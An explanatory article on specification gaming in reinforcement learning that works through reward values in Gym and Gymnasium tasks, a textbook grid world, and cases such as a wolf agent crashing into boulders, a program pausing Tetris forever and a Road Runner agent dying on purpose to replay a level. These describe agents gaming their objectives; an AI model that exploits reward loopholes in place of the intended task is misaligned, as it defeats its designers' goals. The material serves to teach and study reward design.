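# Specification gaming and reward design in simple game environments: how terminal penalties shape what agents learn

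## Rewards, episodes and endings in OpenAI Gym

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. A human designer writes the rule that sets the rewards, trying to express the intended task in numbers, often imperfectly. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended.

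*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the term with a robot arm and two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one, so they rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the red block would have raised that face, but the agent learned to flip the block upside down, which also raised the face and was much easier.

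Such failures are easiest to study in small simulated tasks, where a reader can add up the rewards by hand and see which behaviour earns the most. That depends largely on how an episode ends and what reward or penalty the agent receives when it does.

### The agent, the environment and the return

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard setup, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The interaction is divided into episodes. Each episode begins in a randomly drawn starting state and continues until the environment reaches a terminal state, after which the agent receives no further reward.

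In CartPole, one of the oldest examples, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. According to the *Cart Pole* page of the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains the software, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns +1 at every step. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre.

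A few terms recur from here on. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; "push towards the side the pole leans to" is a policy for CartPole. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight:

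G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. This definition does not refer to the intended task, which is what the designer wants done, whether or not the reward function captures it.

The game Taxi gives a return short enough to work out by hand. A taxi on a small grid has to pick up a passenger and drop the passenger at a destination. The Farama Foundation lists a reward of −1 for each ordinary step, +20 for a delivery and −10 for an attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. Suppose the passenger is aboard and the destination is four squares away. The taxi drives four steps and drops the passenger on the fifth, so the rewards are −1, −1, −1, −1 and +20. Without discounting the return is 16. With γ = 0.9 it is

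−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + (0.6561 × 20) = 9.68.

That figure is the value of the starting square under the policy of driving straight there. A policy that tries to drop the passenger off one square too early, then delivers them to the right square, earns 6 without discounting. A taxi that drives into a wall until the 200-step time limit earns −200.

Discounting reduced the driving penalties by about half a point and the delivery reward by nearly seven. It has the largest effect on whatever comes last, which in many of these tasks is the reward for success or the penalty for failure.

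### Gym and Gymnasium

Researchers had shared test problems long before Gym. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) names CartPole and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must get out of a valley, as early standard benchmarks. It credits a later interface to more than 50 Atari games with driving much of the work combining reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. OpenAI released Gym in 2016 to give such collections a single interface. Calling *reset* starts an episode and returns the first observation. Calling *step* with an action returns the next observation, the reward, some diagnostic information and, in the original design, a true-or-false flag called *done*.

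Brockman and colleagues chose to supply environments but no agents, so that people could write learning algorithms in any style and run them on any task in the collection. They also promised to raise an environment's version number whenever its behaviour changed, since results from before and after a change would not be comparable. This helps anyone studying rewards, because reward values can change between versions. According to the version history in Gym's *Lunar Lander*, a page on a task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, version 1 added 10 points for each leg touching the ground and took them away if the leg lost contact.

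Gym's designers proposed to judge an algorithm by its average reward per episode after training and by how long it took to reach that level. Both measures depend on reward, so an agent that had found a loophole would do well on either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when people use games to compare algorithms, it hardly matters whether the agent solves the task through a loophole. The same behaviour becomes a defect when people want the task itself done, such as stacking blocks.

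By October 2022, users had installed Gym more than 43 million times, and more than 32,000 GitHub projects used it, according to the Farama Foundation's launch announcement (2022). Course material from the Raman Research Institute describes Gym's successor, Gymnasium, as widely used for teaching and for benchmarking basic methods, with the advantage that users don't have to code the environments.

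OpenAI put few resources into Gym after its release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 the company gave control of the code to the volunteers who later formed the Farama Foundation. In October 2022 they moved their work to Gymnasium, a separate continuation of the same code, which most users could adopt by changing one line of their programs. The old Gym documentation site now shows only a notice that Gym has not been maintained since 2022 and does not support NumPy 2.0, a version of Python's main numerical library. Gymnasium is still in active development, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date version 1.3.0 to 22 April 2026.

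### Terminal states and time limits

An episode can end through termination or truncation, and the original *done* flag did not distinguish between them. In *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), termination depends on the state, as when the pole has fallen or the taxi has delivered its passenger. Truncation comes from outside, usually from a time limit, when the task could have continued.

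The distinction matters because most algorithms usually learn values without waiting for the end of an episode. After each step, they move their estimate for the current state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The second part of the target must be 0 at a terminal state, since no further reward can follow, but it must be kept at a truncation, because the agent would have kept receiving rewards if the episode had continued.

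CartPole shows how large the error can be. With γ = 0.99 and an agent that can balance the pole indefinitely, the value of an upright pole is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the time limit stops the episode at step 500 with the pole still upright, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats *done* as termination uses a target of 1, which would be correct if the pole had fallen.

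Many programs did this. Gym recorded the reason for stopping in a field of the diagnostic information, but few users knew about it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022 handled the two endings correctly (DQN is a widely taught value-learning algorithm). The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrect for this reason. The notes give no count to support this claim, though the small sample of tutorials makes it believable.

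From version 0.26, *step* therefore returns two flags, *terminated* and *truncated*. The maintainers considered less disruptive fixes. One was a special version of *done* that would carry the extra information but still work as an ordinary true-or-false value. They rejected it because old programs would have kept running uncorrected, with no error message. Another was to replace the flag with a discount factor, as Google's TensorFlow Agents library does. This had the same drawback and would also have put part of the learning method into a library meant only to describe environments.

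Whether a designer treats the end of an episode as a termination or a truncation can change what counts as good behaviour. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, a car loses no reward by crossing it at a speed certain to cause a crash a moment later. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is slower but keeps the car on the road.

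Whether an ending counts as termination or truncation is partly the designer's choice. A time limit that belongs to the task counts as termination, and a Farama Foundation post advises designers to include the remaining time in the observation, since otherwise the agent cannot tell an early state from a late one. The post treats a robot leaving its permitted area as truncation when the boundary is merely a physical restriction. The Lunar Lander program instead treats drifting off the side of the screen as a failure, which terminates the episode and carries the same penalty as a crash.

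The formal theory treats an ended episode as entering a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. Whether ending is good or bad for the agent therefore depends on the rewards it would have received by continuing. Ending is better than receiving −1 at every further step and worse than receiving +1.

### The reward values of some standard tasks

Designers build reward functions from a small set of parts. A step cost is a small negative reward charged at every step. An alive bonus is a small positive reward for every step on which the agent has not failed. A terminal penalty is a negative reward given once, when the agent enters a terminal state that counts as failure. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards that make the task easier to learn, such as points for getting closer to a goal.

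The values below come from Gymnasium's documentation for Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Mountain Car Continuous, Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Taxi. The LunarLander values come from *lunar_lander.py*, the version 2 source file, except the time limit, which comes from the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page for version 3.

| Environment | Reward per step | Reward for success | Penalty for failure | Does failure end the episode? | Time limit (steps) |
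|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +1, including the last step | none | none | yes | 500 |
| CartPole, optional reward | 0 | none | −1 | yes | 500 |
| MountainCar | −1 | none | no failure state | – | 200 |
| MountainCar, continuous | −0.1 × (action)² | +100 | no failure state | – | 999 |
| FrozenLake | 0 | +1 | 0 | yes | 100 (4×4 map) or 200 (8×8 map) |
| CliffWalking | −1 | none | −100 | no, the agent returns to the start | none listed |
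| Taxi | −1 | +20 | −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off | no | 200 |
| LunarLander | change in a shaping score, minus 0.3 for the main engine or 0.03 for a side engine | +100 | −100 | yes | 1,000 |

Neither CartPole nor MountainCar needs a separate reward or penalty for the ending, because the per-step rewards already give the agent a reason to delay it or reach it sooner. CartPole gives +1 per step and only failure can end an episode early, so the agent does best to keep going as long as possible. In MountainCar, where each step brings −1, the agent does best to reach the goal quickly, since only success can end the episode early.

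By default, only LunarLander has a terminal penalty in the strict sense. CliffWalking gives −100 for falling off the cliff, but the fall sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode, and the agent continues to receive a penalty for each step.

CartPole's terminal penalty is optional, and its effect depends largely on the discount factor. Without discounting, an agent that drops the pole at step 10 and one that drops it at step 400 both have a return of −1, so the reward function gives no reason to prefer the second. With γ = 0.99, the returns are −0.914 and −0.018, so the agent does better by postponing the fall.

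FrozenLake is useful for testing terminal penalties because users can change its rewards. The agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode. By default, a hole gives a reward of 0, the same as running out of time, so any chance of reaching the goal is worth taking. Suppose a user changes the hole's reward to −c. On the 4×4 map, the agent can still safely collect 0 by choosing "up" at every step, because slipping then moves it only sideways along the top row, which has no holes. An attempt that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise ends in a hole has an expected return, without discounting, of p − (1 − p)c. This exceeds 0 only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To do better than staying on the top row, the attempt must succeed more than half the time if the penalty is 1, and more than about 91% of the time if it is 10. A large penalty meant to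 make the agent careful may therefore teach it not to try for the goal at all.

### Three causes of bad behaviour

An agent that stalls on the ice might be doing what earns it the most reward, or it might have learned badly. These look the same on screen but need different fixes, so it helps to work out which of three things has gone wrong.

The reward may favour the wrong policy, as it did with the Lego blocks and with a racing boat that circled to collect bonus targets instead of finishing the course. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". To check for this problem, one can compare the returns of the observed and intended behaviour under the same reward function and discount factor. If the unwanted behaviour has the higher return, further training will not help.

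Sometimes the reward function favours the intended behaviour, but the algorithm has not found the right policy. In the continuous version of MountainCar, the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car must rock back and forth to gather speed. Every push carries a penalty, up to 0.1 per step at full throttle, and the +100 reward arrives only at the flag. An agent that has never reached the flag has seen only penalties, so sitting still for a return of 0 looks best. Yet full throttle on all 999 steps brings a total penalty of 99.9, so even the most wasteful successful run returns +0.1. The agent fails because it has not explored enough, meaning it has not tried enough actions whose results it does not yet know. Towers and colleagues single out Mountain Car as often difficult to solve without a deliberate exploration mechanism. Errors in the learning program, such as the mishandled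 time limits, can also make an agent learn from wrong targets when the reward function is sound.

The simulator may also have a bug. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. As with a bad reward function, the unwanted behaviour earns a high return, but here only because the simulated physics allows a movement that the designer assumed was impossible. Krakovna and colleagues also count this as specification gaming, because they include the training environment in the specification. Distinguishing simulator bugs from bad reward functions is still useful in practice, because the reward function may be fine once the physics is corrected. Many simulator bugs have nothing to do with gaming. For example, the Farama Foundation issued a new version of Taxi in April 2026 because its optional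 rainy mode did not behave as documented.

These causes can hide one another. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole in a bad reward function, so its mediocre policy may be closer to what the designer wanted than a stronger algorithm's policy would be. A reward function that has caused no trouble so far may therefore still be flawed. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

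## A grid with a good exit and a bad exit: how the step cost changes the best policy

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* contains a grid world in which the best policy depends heavily on the reward for an ordinary step. The grid is small enough to solve exactly, without training an agent, so if the best policy leads to the bad exit, the cause is the reward function and not poor learning.

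### The grid

The third edition introduces the grid in its chapter *Making Complex Decisions*. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner and moves up, down, left or right until it reaches one of two exits. One exit gives +1 and the other −1. Each step on the way gives a reward r, which the chapter first sets at −0.04. There is no discounting, so an agent that reaches the good exit after 10 steps has a return of 1 − (10 × 0.04) = 0.6.

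The agent's moves are unreliable. Each goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. An agent that hits a wall or the edge stays where it is. The plan "up, up, right, right, right" would reach the good exit if every move worked, but all five moves work only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. The agent therefore needs a policy that covers every square it might slip into. This is the best one for r = −0.04:

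| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | → | → | → | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | ↑ | wall | ↑ | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | ↑ (start) | ← | ← | ← |

From (3,1), in column 3 of row 1, the good exit is three moves away, but the short route passes through (3,2), where a slip to the right ends the episode at −1. The best policy goes left instead, taking a seven-move route around the wall.

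Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a set of lecture notes, checks this choice by averaging the values of the squares where each move could end:

- left: (0.8 × 0.655) + (0.1 × 0.660) + (0.1 × 0.611) = 0.651
- up: (0.8 × 0.660) + (0.1 × 0.655) + (0.1 × 0.388) = 0.632

The low figure of 0.388 is for the bottom-right corner, directly below the bad exit. An agent that slips into that corner has trouble getting out safely. Moving left is better by only about 0.02, so a modest change in the step cost can reverse the choice.

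### How the best policy changes with r

The table below gives the third edition's ranges for r. The last two columns come from solving the grid's equations for an agent that starts at (3,1) and follows the policy in that row.

| Reward per step, r | Best policy | First move from (3,1) | Average steps to an exit | Chance of ending at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one | right | 2.5 | 98.9% |
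| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the short, risky route to +1 | up | 3.8 | 13.5% |
| −0.04 | takes the long route to +1 | left | 8.4 | 2.6% |
| −0.0221 to 0 | takes the long route and no risks at all | left | 10.3 | 0% |
| above 0 | never leaves | any | no exit | 0% |

In the gaps between these ranges other policies are best, six of them according to the textbook, which leaves finding them as an exercise.

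The exits keep the same rewards throughout. When the step penalty is very large, the agent accepts the −1 exit to avoid taking more steps. As the penalty shrinks, the agent takes more steps to avoid the bad exit. The long route takes about 4.6 more steps on average than the short one and raises the expected reward at the exit from 0.73 to 0.95, so the two policies tie when the step penalty is about 0.22 / 4.6 = 0.048. Near the tie, an agent does slightly better by going up from (3,1) but left from (2,1), which moves the exact switch at (3,1) to 0.0448.

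When the step penalty is as small as r = −0.02, the best policy in the bottom-right corner is to push down against the edge of the grid, because that is the only move that cannot take the agent into the bad exit. The agent leaves the corner only when it slips to the left, which takes ten steps on average. Those ten steps lower its total reward by only 0.2, so avoiding the bad exit this way is worthwhile, even though a person watching might think the program was broken.

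If r is above 0, the agent earns more by staying than by leaving, and without a time limit its return is infinite. The textbook calls a policy proper if it is sure to reach an exit eventually, so staying for ever is improper. With discounting, the return is finite, and staying for ever beats stepping through an adjacent good exit only if r is greater than 1 − γ, assuming the moves are reliable. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01, so a reward of 0.02 per step would keep the agent from leaving, but 0.005 would not.

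A deadline can have the same effect as a high step cost. *Making Complex Decisions* points out that with three steps left, an agent at (3,1) must go up to have any chance of reaching +1. With 100 steps left, it has plenty of time to go left.

The thresholds vary a little between versions of the textbook's material. *Complex decisions*, an older set of slides for the same chapter, puts the start of the no-risk range at −0.0218 and gives −0.0480 to −0.0274 as the range for the policy that is best at −0.04. Two of the third edition's thresholds are slightly wrong. An exact solution gives −1.6497 instead of −1.6284 and −0.4526 instead of −0.4278.

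The error at −1.6284 matters for (3,2), the square beside the bad exit. When r is below −1.6284, the University of Waterloo's *Markov Decision Process* notes give entering the bad exit as the best move from (3,2), while Gao gives going up towards the good exit. Going up is correct only when r is between −1.6497 and −1.6284, and entering the bad exit is correct when r is below −1.6497.

The threshold of −0.4526 comes from the bottom-right corner, where the bad exit is above the agent and (3,1) is to its left. If the agent goes left, it reaches (3,1) with probability 0.8 and slips into the bad exit with probability 0.1. If it goes up, these two probabilities swap. Either way, it stays put with probability 0.1, so going left is better exactly when the value of (3,1) is above −1. Under the short-route policy, that value is 0.729 + 3.82r, the expected exit reward plus r for each of 3.82 steps,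 which equals −1 when r = −0.4526. When r is lower than this, the agent does better by going up into the bad exit.

### A corridor to solve by hand

The same comparison is simpler in a corridor where every move succeeds. Suppose that an agent stands beside a pit. Stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of −P. A prize of G lies n steps ahead and also ends the episode, and each step towards it costs c. Without discounting, the returns are:

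- fail now: −P
- walk to the prize: G − nc

Failing now is the better choice when −P > G − nc, which rearranges to

c > (G + P) / n.

With a prize of 1, a penalty of 1 and five steps to walk, the limit on the step cost is 2/5 = 0.4. At a step cost of 0.3, walking returns −0.5, which is better than the pit's −1, but at 0.5 it returns −1.5, which is worse. Lengthening the corridor to 20 steps lowers the limit to 0.1, while raising the penalty to 10 in the five-step corridor increases it to 2.2.

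The rule depends only on the sum of the prize and the penalty, so in this corridor a designer could add 1 to either and get the same protection against deliberate failure. When moves are unreliable, however, a larger penalty makes the agent more cautious, while a larger prize makes it more willing to take risks, as with the attempts to cross the ice in FrozenLake.

If the bad exit is m steps away and each of those steps also has cost c, the limit becomes (G + P) / (n − m). From (3,2) in the grid, the bad exit is one move away and the good exit is two, so the formula gives a limit of 2, while the true limit is 1.65. From the bottom-right corner, the distances are one and four, so the formula gives 0.67, while the true limit is 0.45. The true limits are lower because slips lengthen the route to the good exit and sometimes send the agent into the bad one.

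Discounting raises the limit on the step cost only modestly, because it shrinks the later step costs along with the prize. In the 20-step corridor with a prize and penalty of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 raises the limit from 0.1 to about 0.13.

Setting the step cost to zero removes the agent's reason to fail, but without discounting it also removes any reason to finish quickly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, includes an exercise about a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement. Every escape has the same return, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The usual remedy is a reward of −1 per step, which brings back the question of how large a step cost is safe.

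### Adding the same constant to every reward

When every episode has the same length, only the differences between rewards matter, so a designer can add 2 to every reward, or subtract 4, without changing the task. The same shift can change the task when the agent's own choices determine how long the episode lasts.

Adding a constant k to every reward in an episode of T steps changes its return by kT. If T is the same for every policy, all returns shift by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If T depends on the policy, longer episodes gain more from a positive k and lose more from a negative one.

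The corridor shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the prize and the penalty are both 10, the distance is five steps, and each step costs 1. The agent can also stand still, at the same cost per step, until a time limit of 100 steps.

| Policy | Steps | Original return | After subtracting 4 from every reward | After adding 2 to every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step into the pit | 1 | −10 | **−14** | −8 |
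| Walk to the prize | 5 | **5** | −15 | 15 |
| Stand still | 100 | −100 | −500 | **100** |

The bold figure in each column marks the best policy. With the original rewards, the agent walks to the prize. Subtracting 4 from every reward sends it into the pit, and adding 2 to every reward makes it stand still until time runs out. The differences between the rewards are the same in all three versions.

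The offset matters because rewards stay at zero after an episode ends, in what *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the absorbing state. A designer who subtracts 4 from every reward during the episode usually leaves those zeros alone, so ending the episode becomes more attractive. Subtracting 4 from the zeros as well restores the original order. If every episode in the example is extended to 100 steps this way, the pit returns −410, the prize −395 and standing still −500, each 400 below its original value.

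In a task that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward adds k / (1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy, so the best policy stays the same. A programmer who assumes this also holds in an episodic task can change the best policy without noticing.

This causes trouble for systems that learn a reward function from people. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the program looks for rewards whose totals would explain the person's choices. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals by the same amount. The program therefore can't infer the constant from the choices, though the constant may still determine whether the best policy is to finish the episode. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) identifies this problem in variable-horizon tasks, where episodes from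 the same state can differ in length. It suggests that the problem may partly explain why earlier researchers often forced tasks to a fixed length.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes adding the absorbing state to the training data, with a reward fixed at 0, to give the learned rewards a reference point. The paper tests this on a learned function that scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, so the best action should score 0. Including the absorbing state brought the highest scores closer to 0 at every training set size. This supports the proposal, but does not by itself show that agents trained on the learned scores finish their tasks.

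A designer can change the reward at every step without changing which policies are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the relevant theorem, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is 0 at every terminal state, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every policy.

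An ordinary constant offset does not meet the condition at terminal states. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the designer gives every non-terminal state a potential of 400 and every terminal state a potential of 0. An ordinary step then receives an extra (0.99 × 400) − 400 = −4, the same as the offset that sent the agent into the pit. But a step that ends the episode receives an extra −400, which equals the discounted sum of −4 per step forever, so the agent can no longer reduce its total penalty by ending early.

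### What a penalty is worth

In the corridor, the agent chooses the pit when the penalty is 14 and avoids it when the penalty is 8. The size of a terminal penalty alone doesn't show whether it will deter the agent, because the penalty must be worse than the return the agent can expect by continuing. That return depends on the step cost, the prize, the distance and the chance of accidents. A designer who doubles the step cost to make an agent hurry also makes the terminal penalty a weaker deterrent, even though its value stays the same.

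The comparison also depends on how well the agent can currently perform. With the original rewards in the corridor, walking straight to the prize returns 5. An agent that has not yet learned the way and wanders for 30 steps before finding the prize gets −20, so from its experience the pit, at −10, looks better. This is a failure of learning, like that of the MountainCar agent that never reaches the flag. If the prize really were 30 steps away, entering the pit would be the best policy. Because both agents would end up in the pit, judging a case like the simulated wolf that ran into a boulder requires the same comparison of returns.

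## The wolf that ran into the boulder, and other agents that end or stall the game

In 2021 a simple chase game went viral on the Chinese internet because its wolf, trained to catch sheep, learned to kill itself instead. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, lists the rewards as +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a boulder and −0.1 for each second of delay. After an initial 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned that it lost fewer points by running into a boulder than by chasing a sheep and failing.

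Many viewers saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the sheep to the promotions and bonuses that a temporary worker never gets, and the crash to *tangping* ("lying flat"), a popular term for refusing to work overtime. Others blamed the designers' choice of rewards, and Ding's subtitle also calls the wolf a misspecified AI system. But one of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and with more iterations the wolf did learn to catch sheep.

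If crashing had been the best policy under these rewards, further training should have made the wolf crash more reliably. If crashing was best only for a wolf that hunted badly, the wolf could stop crashing as it learned to hunt better. We can judge from the reward values which is more likely.

### When crashing beats chasing

The comparison depends on how long a failed chase lasts. Suppose that a round lasts at most 30 seconds, that one catch ends it, that a successful chase takes 10 seconds and that the wolf can reach a boulder in 2. Without discounting, the returns are:

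- catch a sheep: 10 − (10 × 0.1) = 9
- chase until time runs out: −(30 × 0.1) = −3
- crash at once: −1 − (2 × 0.1) = −1.2

A wolf that catches a sheep with probability p, and otherwise runs out of time, can expect 9p − 3(1 − p) = 12p − 3 from chasing. This equals −1.2 when p = 0.15. A wolf that succeeds in 5% of its chases expects −2.4, so it does better by crashing. One that succeeds half the time expects +3 and should hunt. If the wolf could go on to catch more sheep in the same round, hunting would be better than crashing at an even lower success rate.

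A longer time limit makes failure more expensive and raises the break-even point:

| Time limit | Return from a failed chase | Crashing pays below this catch rate (penalty of 1) | Crashing pays below this catch rate (penalty of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | −1.2 | never pays | never pays |
| 30 seconds | −3 | 15% | never pays |
| 60 seconds | −6 | 32% | never pays |
| 120 seconds | −12 | 51% | 9% |

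An untrained wolf moves more or less at random and rarely catches anything, so it starts below the break-even point. The learning algorithm then increases the wolf's return by moving it towards the boulder. The wolf could therefore get worse at hunting during training, with its average return rising from −2.4 to −1.2 while its catches fell to zero.

Crashing also gives the wolf less practice. In the 30-second example, a wolf that dies after 2 seconds spends a fifteenth as long in the game as one that chases until time runs out. Its policy is a local optimum, which means that small changes make it worse even though a very different policy would be better. The wolf can escape if the algorithm keeps trying some random actions, because an occasional catch returns 9 and makes the next chase slightly more likely.

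The wolf's recovery supports Sdust's explanation. ChinAI attributes the improvement to more training and mentions no change to the rewards. Under those rewards, a skilled wolf scored better by hunting and an unskilled one by crashing, so the early wolf had failed to learn the best policy.

### Changing the penalty from 1 to 10

The critics of the reward values still have a point. With a penalty of 10, crashing at once returns −10.2, compared with −3 for a failed chase. With a 30-second limit, any penalty above 2.8 would have removed the reason to crash on purpose.

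But an unskilled wolf also hits boulders by accident. Suppose it catches a sheep in 5% of its chases, crashes after 10 seconds in 50% and runs out of time in the rest. A skilled wolf catches a sheep in 90% of its chases, crashes in 5% and runs out of time in 5%. Either wolf could also stand still for the whole round.

| Behaviour | Penalty 1, time cost 0.1 per second | Penalty 10, time cost 0.1 per second | Penalty 1, time cost 0.02 per second |
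|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at once | −1.2 | −10.2 | −1.04 |
| Stand still | −3 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Chase, as a beginner | −1.9 | −6.4 | −0.38 |
| Chase, as a skilled wolf | 7.85 | 7.4 | 8.73 |

The skilled wolf should hunt under all three sets of rewards. The beginner should crash under the original rewards and stand still when the penalty is 10. The larger penalty stops the deliberate crashes, but it makes moving so risky that the beginner does best by standing still, like the FrozenLake agent on the top row. The larger penalty would work better on a wolf that could already steer around boulders, since any chance of a catch would then make chasing better than standing still.

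Reducing the time penalty works better in this example. At 0.02 per second, even the beginner should chase, so it gets the practice it needs. The wolf still has a reason to hurry, because catching a sheep after 10 seconds earns 0.4 more than catching one after 30.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. The small crash penalty and the time penalty together gave the inexperienced wolf a reason to crash, but they did not make crashing the best policy for a wolf that could hunt.

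### Pausing Tetris for ever

The wolf ended the game because continuing lowered its score. A program that Tom Murphy wrote to play Nintendo games had the opposite incentive, since waiting carried no penalty.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) appeared on 1 April at a humorous conference, but it describes real programs for playing console games without reinforcement learning or a reward function written for each game. Murphy played a game briefly and recorded his button presses. One program then searched the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to rise as he played, such as the score or the level number. Another tried many sequences of button presses on a simulated console and chose those that made these values rise.

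In Tetris, the method stacked pieces carelessly and never completed a line, probably because it counted the few points the game awards for placing a piece as progress. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed Start and left the game paused.

Losing carried no explicit penalty, but it would have stopped the values the program tracked from rising further. Pausing prevented the loss, and the objective had no equivalent of a per-step penalty to discourage it. Pausing may even have brought a small gain. Murphy suggested that when the program paused another game, Bubble Bobble, some memory values, such as the position in the music, kept rising and made the pause look like modest progress.

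The program could pause the game because it built its play from button sequences in the recording, and Murphy had pressed Start to get through the menus. He could have prevented the stall by banning the button, but he was reluctant to. In Bubble Bobble, the program paused to wait for a promising sequence of moves. On its last life, it once paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Earlier in the same game it had wasted its spare lives, apparently because dying returned it quickly to the corner of the screen.

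A stronger Tetris program would take longer to fill the screen, but whenever every possible move led to defeat, pausing would still score at least as well as losing. The fault is therefore in the objective, whereas the wolf's rewards already made hunting the better choice once it had enough skill.

A step penalty would help, though a large terminal penalty could undo its effect. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent in the same position receives a penalty of c at each step, paused or not. The total discounted penalty for pausing for ever is c / (1 − γ), which is 10 when c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If the penalty for losing at the next step is more than about 10, the agent still does better by pausing for ever. Without discounting, the total penalty for pausing grows without limit, so no finite penalty for losing can make pausing for ever the better choice unless a time limit ends the pause.

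### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from the Coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent kills itself to earn more points. If it dies at the right moment in level one, it repeats part of the level. It scores more there than it would on level two, which takes a long time to master.

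The death uses up a life but takes no points away, so the agent loses only what it could have earned with that life later. With invented numbers, suppose that using a life to replay the level brings 3,000 points. The agent does better to die if it would earn only 1,000 points with that life on level two, but not if it would earn 10,000.

Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. It would then resemble the wolf's crash, a habit that benefits the agent only until it learns to do something better. By contrast, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists Road Runner among eight Atari games in which simple random exploration leads to a "score exploit", meaning that the agent maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It describes such behaviour as optimal by the benchmark's standard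 but uninteresting to humans.

The second description may be correct even for an expert. A player who never needs the spare lives could use them to replay part of level one, then carry on to level two with the last life. The replays would add points, and their only drawback would be the time they take, which matters if later rewards are discounted or the game has a time limit. More training would fix the problem in an agent that is simply bad at level two, but it might teach an expert to collect the extra points first. Testing this would require comparing an expert's return with and without the replays.

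### Treating a lost life as the end of an episode

Researchers often train Atari agents with episodes that end when the agent loses a life. This would remove the incentive to die in Road Runner, although they adopted it for another reason. Most of them run these games through the Arcade Learning Environment, whose original benchmark ended an episode only when the game was over. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that this often made it hard for agents to learn that losing a life matters. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained DQN (2015) with the shorter episodes, but still tested it on whole games.

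This acts as a terminal penalty even though the reward function doesn't contain one. If a lost life counts as terminal, DQN's learning target no longer includes the discounted value of the next state:

- the game continues: target = r + γV(next life)
- the lost life counts as terminal: target = r

V(next life) is the return the agent can expect from the start of its next life. The hidden penalty is therefore γV(next life). If an agent loses the ball in Breakout, receives no reward for that step and could expect a discounted return of 20 points from its next life, the target falls from 19.8 to 0 when γ = 0.99. The designer has in effect imposed a 19.8-point penalty for losing the ball without choosing that number.

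The penalty also changes as the agent learns. A beginner that can expect only 2 points from its next life loses 1.98 by dying, while a better player loses more. On the last life the penalty is zero, because no further reward could have followed. In Road Runner, the points from repeating level one would no longer count in favour of dying, because they would come after the apparent end of the episode.

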